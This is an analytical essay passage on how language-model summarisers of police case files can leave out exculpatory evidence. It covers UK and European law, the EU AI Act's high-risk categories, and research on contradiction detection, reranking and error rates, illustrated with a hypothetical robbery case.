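IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reported on June 8, 2026 that forces in England and Wales had already been ordered to stop using AI in court statements and other criminal justice work. Several forces had begun using commercial tools before they had been fully assessed. Police Professional's *AI to play bigger role in efforts to tackle court delays*, from the same month, describes the instruction more mildly, as advice to pause some uses of commercial tools while standards were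 developed. In both accounts, the instruction applied to some uses of AI and did not ban it from policing.

Police chiefs formally launched PoliceAI two days after the IBTimes report. The NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) explains that it grew out of their own AI program. PoliceAI's head, Alex Murray, has told forces to slow down and make sure tools are properly assessed. At the same time, PoliceAI is developing tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027.

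The public concern behind the pause was mainly about invented facts. In an article republished by Police Professional, computing lecturer Simon Thorne recommends checking important AI-generated material against the original evidence, and accepts that this will take up some of the time saved. This check would catch many invented facts, but it would miss most omissions.

### European cases on searching seized data

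England and Wales, like most of Europe, are also subject to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial, including adequate time and facilities to prepare a defense. In 2019, the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases on how this right applies when the prosecution holds far more data than anyone can read.

*Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* concerned former executives of the bank Kaupthing. Investigators had seized a vast amount of data and used a program called Clearwell to search it and tag documents that might be relevant. They then chose a smaller set for the case file. The executives complained that they couldn't search the rest.

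The Court treated the full collection and the tagged documents differently. It accepted that prosecutors could sift the full collection to make the case manageable. Since they didn't know what most of it contained, they had no advantage over the defense, and the sifting was not withholding evidence in the usual sense. But the Court added that letting the defense help set the criteria for relevance would be an important safeguard.

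The prosecutors did know something about the tagged documents, and they had chosen among them without involving the defense or a judge. The Court said refusing to let the defense search these documents would in principle raise a problem under Article 6. It found no violation on this complaint because the executives had never formally asked a court to order access or further searches.

In *Rook v. Germany*, investigators in a corruption case had collected about 45,000 phone calls and 14 million electronic files. The defense complained that it had too little time and access to examine them. The Court found no violation. It held that, in a case of that size, the defense didn't need an opportunity to read and listen to every item, and that it had received adequate access to the material.

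These judgments leave a gap like the one in American law. If software ranks the sister's message near the bottom and nobody reads it, prosecutors can argue that they had no advantage over Reed. But the Icelandic reasoning fits language models less well than it fits keyword searches. If a model has assessed every message on Marcus's phone against the prosecutor's criteria, it is harder to call the phone's contents unprocessed material. Reed's lawyer could argue that all the messages are closer to the tagged documents. The Strasbourg court does not seem to have decided this.

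The prompt would be the modern equivalent of the criteria for relevance, so the *Einarsson* safeguard supports letting the defense suggest changes to the prompt. Leveson's proposal on defense search terms also supports this. However, a prompt gives less control than a keyword because two models can apply the same instruction differently. Letting the defense run its own searches would be a stronger safeguard, and the defense would not have to reveal its whole strategy to the prosecution.

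### The Swiss duty to investigate both sides

Swiss prosecutors lead investigations themselves, and Article 6 of the Swiss Criminal Procedure Code requires the authorities to examine incriminating and exculpatory circumstances with equal care. German prosecutors have a similar duty. When Cho and colleagues ran tests on Swiss judgments, their prosecutor prompt reflected the Swiss rule by telling the model to consider both kinds of circumstances.

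If a file holds 120 incriminating facts and ten favorable ones, equal care doesn't require a summary to include the same number of each. But a prosecutor who relies on a tool that tends to leave out the only alibi has arguably not examined that alibi with any care. The duty also makes it hard to defend searching only for evidence of guilt, even if the prosecutor later hands over the whole file.

The defense can usually inspect the file after the authorities have first interviewed the accused and collected the most important evidence. It can then check a summary against its sources, but only for material that the authorities put in the file.

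The risk may be greatest in minor cases. Swiss prosecutors resolve most criminal cases through penalty orders, which can impose up to six months in prison without a trial. An order becomes final unless someone objects within ten days. A prosecutor who issued an order after reading an incomplete AI summary could convict a person without any judge seeing the file. The accused can force a fuller examination by objecting, but may not have a lawyer or realize what the prosecutor overlooked.

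### Whether the EU AI Act covers summarizers

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems. These include tools that law enforcement authorities, including prosecutors, use to evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting crimes. The duties for these tools were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act does not govern police in Britain or Switzerland, though companies from those countries must follow it when they sell tools in the EU.

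Whether a summarizer belongs in this category depends largely on the purpose that its provider gives it. The wording suggests these answers, though regulators and courts could disagree:

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores how believable each witness is | Yes |
| Identifies contradictions and suggests which account to trust | Probably |
| Identifies contradictions without comment | Unclear |
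| Summarizes statements | Probably not |
| Searches or indexes the file | Probably not |

The best argument for including summarizers is that choosing between accounts can amount to evaluating them. If five witnesses say Reed was at the shop and his sister says he was at her flat, a summary that gives only the five witnesses' account in effect treats hers as not worth mentioning. A provider would reply that the tool selects for importance and never assesses whether anyone is telling the truth.

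A tool in a listed category can avoid being classed as high-risk if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk to people's rights. The Act's introductory text gives indexing, searching and processing text as examples of such work. A provider could claim this exception for a summarizer, but the claim would be weak if officers decided whom to charge after reading only the summary. The exception doesn't apply to tools that profile people, which might include one that analyzes a suspect's behavior or movements.

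A separate category covers tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law. A summary of the evidence written for a judge could therefore be high-risk even when the same summary written for a detective is not. This distinction makes little sense for omissions, since the detective's summary may determine whether the case reaches a judge.

A similar problem arises with police tools. A tool that leaves out the sister's alibi might face none of the strict rules that would apply to one that scored the alibi as 20% reliable, even though a reader who sees the score at least knows that the alibi exists.

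If a summarizer did count as high-risk, its provider would have to manage foreseeable risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. People affected by certain decisions based on it could ask for an explanation of its role, subject to exceptions. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't prescribe a test of how many favorable facts a summary keeps. Unless regulators or technical standards require one, a provider might measure only whether the sentences in its summaries are true.

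## Using language models to find and keep favorable evidence

A language model can also find favorable evidence that nobody would otherwise read. The Serious Fraud Office's largest case has about 48 million documents, and Braun reported that many American defense attorneys never review the evidence they receive. In cases like these, if software doesn't search the evidence, however imperfectly, often nobody will. Software can check each of the 100,000 messages on Marcus's phone for anything about where Daniel Reed was on the night of the robbery, then check them all again for a different question.

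People also miss things in documents they do read. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in artificial legal documents, and human evaluators noticed them in only 43% of cases.

Some newer models also seem better at noticing when a file lacks evidence. Bi and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 23 of their accident and breakdown files. It closed 87% of the cases when it had the full file, but 35% after the researchers removed the evidence that supported the conclusion. When they removed the same number of other items instead, it closed 83%. They ran the model once per case, so these figures are rough, but the drop to 35% is far larger than Gemini 3.8 Flash's drop.

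### What innocence projects and vendors report

No public defender's office or innocence project appears to have published how much favorable evidence a language model tool finds or misses. In *Innocence Discovery Lab*, Ibrahim, Dao and Shah used language models to extract data from real wrongful conviction files, including some from the Innocence Project New Orleans. HRDAG's *Tech Note* (2024) describes a follow-up with newer models. These files are the right kind for measuring this, but the work mainly identified police officers and their roles, which are easier to define than evidence of innocence.

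The Innocence Project's *The Gift of Time* (2025) credits Relativity's software with helping to free Ian Schweitzer, who spent 23 years in prison for a murder in Hawaii that he didn't commit. His lawyers had over 65,000 pages of material. The software made scanned pages searchable and let two teams work on them together, and one of the lawyers said it saved time. But the court vacated the conviction after new DNA testing and a new analysis of tire tracks and bite marks. The account doesn't mention any favorable document that the AI found. Relativity was the lead sponsor of the Innocence Network's conference.

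Vendors make larger claims. Thomson Reuters' *What Brady compliance looks like in 2026* cites an internal study in which its CoCounsel Legal tool cut evidence review from more than eight hours to about 90 minutes. Reduct's *Why Generic AI Summaries Miss the Mark for Defense Teams* (2026) describes a defender in Aurora who used its search tool to find a racial slur hours into body-camera audio, which became the turning point in a trial that ended in acquittal. If the story is accurate, a good search helped one defendant. Neither company reports how often its tool misses favorable evidence, and a tool could save time by skipping pages that contain it.

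### Finding contradictions between statements

Better evidence comes from academic tests of software that looks for contradictions. A contradiction doesn't always help the accused, but it often gives the defense something to use in cross-examination. An alibi, for example, contradicts the claim that the suspect was at the scene.

Comparing everything with everything is impractical. A file with *n* statements of fact has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 40,000 statements make about 800 million. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, reduce the number in four steps:

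1. A model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it is about and whom it covers.
2. The software finds the 25 clauses most likely to contradict each one.
3. A fast, cheap model discards pairs with no plausible conflict.
4. A stronger model rereads each remaining pair along with the five clauses before and after each clause.

The second step addresses the tendency of search software to match topics rather than sides. For each clause, a model invents a statement that would contradict it, and the software scores every candidate *x* against both:

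score(x) = ½ cos(c, x) + ½ cos(h, x)

Here c is the list of numbers for the original clause, and h is the list for its invented opposite. For "Reed was in the shop at eleven," the model might invent "Reed was at someone's home at eleven," which is much closer to his sister's statement.

Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in a local government's personnel policies. With GPT-5.1 doing the last step, the software found 76 of them and raised five false alarms. When the model received each pair of clauses without the surrounding text, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms. The software also found five real contradictions in the published policies of a university and the U.S. Department of Defense.

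The details are less encouraging for case files. Across the models tested, the last step confirmed 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a single document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. Of the 24 contradictions that the software missed, GPT-5.1 rejected 16, usually because it treated the two clauses as covering different situations. That is often a sensible way to resolve an apparent conflict between policies, but in Reed's case it could mean concluding that his sister was probably thinking of another evening.

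Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, tested where the difficulty lies. They gave models two accounts of the same subject, such as two news reports or two reviews of a paper. The best of the 14 models, Gemma 4 31B, had these F1 scores for conflicts:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Two sentences that might conflict | 87% |
| The relevant sentences from each account, not yet paired | 75% |
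| Both complete accounts | 49% |

The model could usually recognize a conflict but often failed to find it. It was much better at listing facts that appeared in only one account, scoring about 76%. That is encouraging for evidence such as a lone alibi or a sighting of a gray van outside the shop, which might not directly contradict anything. All 14 models tested were fairly small, and other models produced most of the reference answers, although people checked a sample.

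### Listing facts before summarizing

Before summarizing a case file, a model can go through it one document at a time and copy every fact into a table, with the exact words and the page number. It then shortens the table into a summary, rather than reducing the whole file to two pages in one step. Because the table doesn't have to be short, it has room for the sister's statement as well as the five reports that name Reed as the robber.

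This method is closer to the fact-by-fact checks that worked best on medical notes than to summarizing each document and merging the results, which made summaries less faithful in the tests of position bias described earlier. Nobody seems to have tested this method on a police file.

A fact can lose its meaning when separated from its document. "He left at midnight" is useless unless the reader knows who left and where he left from. The sentence of context that Sami and colleagues added to each clause helps. On university regulations, it raised the share of contradictions with a matching clause in the top 20 search results from 74% to 98%, but on the local government's policies the share rose only from 80% to 81%.

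The main drawback is the table's length. If 2,000 documents contain 20 facts each, the table has 40,000 rows, and few people will read it all. People can still search it and check summaries against it. The model must also record facts that seem trivial, such as which hand the robber used, because filtering them out at this stage could again leave out favorable evidence.

### A separate section for contrary evidence

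A summary could have a fixed section for evidence that points away from the suspect, and the tool could make a separate request to fill it. In the invented robbery file, the summary had room for 80 facts and included one of the ten favorable ones. Reserving space for all ten would push out only nine of the other 79.

Research on tax cases supports asking about contradictory evidence in a separate request. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six models cases with contradictory facts. When asked to calculate the tax, the strongest models ignored the conflict and gave the answer they would have given without it, but they reported the conflict when asked to check the same facts. Sending each model one extra request made all six more likely to decline to answer contradictory cases, with little loss of accuracy on the others. A detective's tool might similarly write a coherent account of the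 robbery and mention the alibi only when someone asks what contradicts that account.

Jeong and Lee gave a model the role of a defense lawyer who disputes the assumptions behind a guilty verdict, and report that this reduced the bias toward guilt in their Korean cases. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) treats confirmation bias as a problem with how a model chooses what evidence to test, which is a reason to start before the writing stage. A model that writes the contrary section from documents retrieved to prove guilt may have little to include. The section therefore needs its own search, as with ranking software.

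Readers may skip the section, or take "none found" to mean that no favorable evidence exists. The tool may also fill the section with weak points, such as the color of a jacket, that make the alibi listed beside them look weak too.

### Choosing the best of several summaries

Because a model's output varies, a tool can write several summaries and keep the best, a method called reranking. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tried this on articles giving the left's or the right's view of a political topic. A small Llama model wrote nine summaries, and a Qwen model scored each for coverage and faithfulness. The researchers also trained the Llama model to prefer the kind of summary that scored well. People then compared the results with the key points in the articles:

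| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One summary | 34.7% | 64.2% |
| Best of nine | 41.0% | 67.3% |
| After training | 43.7% | 72.4% |

Reranking helped more than having the model criticize and revise its own summary or having several models debate. But even after training, the average summary left out 2.5 key points and kept 1.7.

The method can't add a fact that none of the summaries contains. If each summary had an independent 10% chance of including Reed's alibi, at least one of nine would include it 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). That estimate is optimistic, because a model tends to include and omit the same facts each time. The scorer would also have to pick a summary that includes the alibi, but one fact in 200 changes overall coverage by only half a percentage point. For case files, scoring the coverage of favorable facts separately, or collecting those facts from all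 nine summaries, would make more sense.

Changing the prompt between attempts may help. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found that no single combination of model and prompt caught every real contradiction in privacy policies, and that using different prompts together could catch more. Writing nine summaries also costs about nine times as much as writing one, plus the cost of scoring them.

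### Links, lists of omissions and logs

Many tools now link each statement in a summary to its source. Reduct links to the moment in a recording, and Thomson Reuters advertises footnotes that users can check. Links make it easier to catch invented statements. They can also help readers find a qualifier that the summary dropped. For example, an officer who plays the shopkeeper's identification of Reed may hear "but it was dark" in the next sentence. Links don't help readers find a statement that the summary leaves out entirely, because an omitted statement has no link.

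A list of what the summary left out fills that gap. The simplest version lists every unused document by type. An officer would see the sister's name under "witness statements not used." A model doesn't have to decide what matters to make this list. If two files differed only in the sister's statement, their lists would differ even if their summaries were identical.

Such a list misses facts that the summary omits from the documents it does use. A list of omitted facts would include them, but it would have 120 entries even for the small robbery file. Sorting it by importance would make it easier to read but would mean trusting a model's judgment again. Nobody seems to have tested whether officers read either kind of list.

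If police keep the prompts, model version, settings and list of files searched, the search can be investigated later. A tester could plant an alibi in a copy of Reed's file and repeat the original request, unless the vendor has withdrawn the model. Thomson Reuters says its tool logs every step. But even a complete log only records what the tool did, so it can't by itself show that the search was good. Keeping these records would also give police more material to store and perhaps disclose.

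### Giving the defense the same tool

Reed's lawyer knows what Reed says happened and has more reason than anyone to look for evidence that supports it. If the defense had the full files and the same software, the person best placed to write the question could run the search. According to Legal Theory Blog, Turner argues for public investment to make reliable AI tools broadly accessible to criminal lawyers. She also warns that a defense attorney who defers too much to AI and therefore misses favorable evidence may be giving constitutionally ineffective assistance.

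The defense would need a private workspace, because its questions would reveal its strategy. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) suggests that open-source models could protect confidentiality and make public defenders less dependent on vendors. The defense might also benefit from using a different model than the prosecution, because if both sides use the same one, they may miss the same message.

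### Too many flags

A model asked to find anything favorable may flag so much that reviewers stop reading. Sami and colleagues found that asking a model for every contradiction in a whole document produced seven or eight false alarms for each real one. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicting rules in documents that govern how AI models behave. Asking a model directly produced 221 candidates, three of them real, while having the model verify possible conflicts produced 13, five of them real.

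Suppose the table of 40,000 facts includes 20 that are favorable, and a first search catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. A second check then keeps the same proportions of real and false flags as GPT-5.1 did on the local government's policies:

| | Real flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| After the first search | 18 | 800 |
| After the second check | 15 | 19 |

The second check shortens the list enough for anyone to read, but it loses three favorable facts, so the tool should move rejected flags further down the list instead of deleting them. Reading all 818 flags at half a minute each would take about seven hours, which is too long for a shoplifting case but very little time for a murder case.

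### Evidence that nobody recognizes yet

A tool may be unable to identify favorable evidence until the defense explains its case. This is a serious problem for a summary that no one revises. It matters less with a searchable table of facts, because anyone can search it again when Reed says that another man committed the robbery. The table will still include the gray van, even if the first search missed it. Police could also search at the start for evidence supporting common defenses.

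This works only if someone repeats the search. A suspect who pleads guilty early may never set out a defense, and police may have no reason to search again.

### Lists that look complete

The better a list of favorable evidence looks, the less reason anyone has to open the file. Suppose half of all files contain a favorable fact that conflicts with another document, and the tool misses 43% of such facts, roughly its miss rate for contradictions between documents in the policy test. Even if it never raised a false alarm, a file with an empty list would still have a 30% chance of containing one:

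(0.5 × 0.43) / (0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5) ≈ 30%

The tool could print its measured miss rate beside the list of favorable evidence, along with what it searched for and which files it couldn't open. "No alibi found in 1,940 documents; 60 unreadable" is less likely to mislead than "no exculpatory evidence." But such warnings are easy to ignore, and whether the list helps a client depends on what the lawyer would have done without it. Even a list that misses 43% of the favorable evidence is a large improvement if the lawyer was never going to open the file, but it could lead a lawyer who would have read every page to stop reading.
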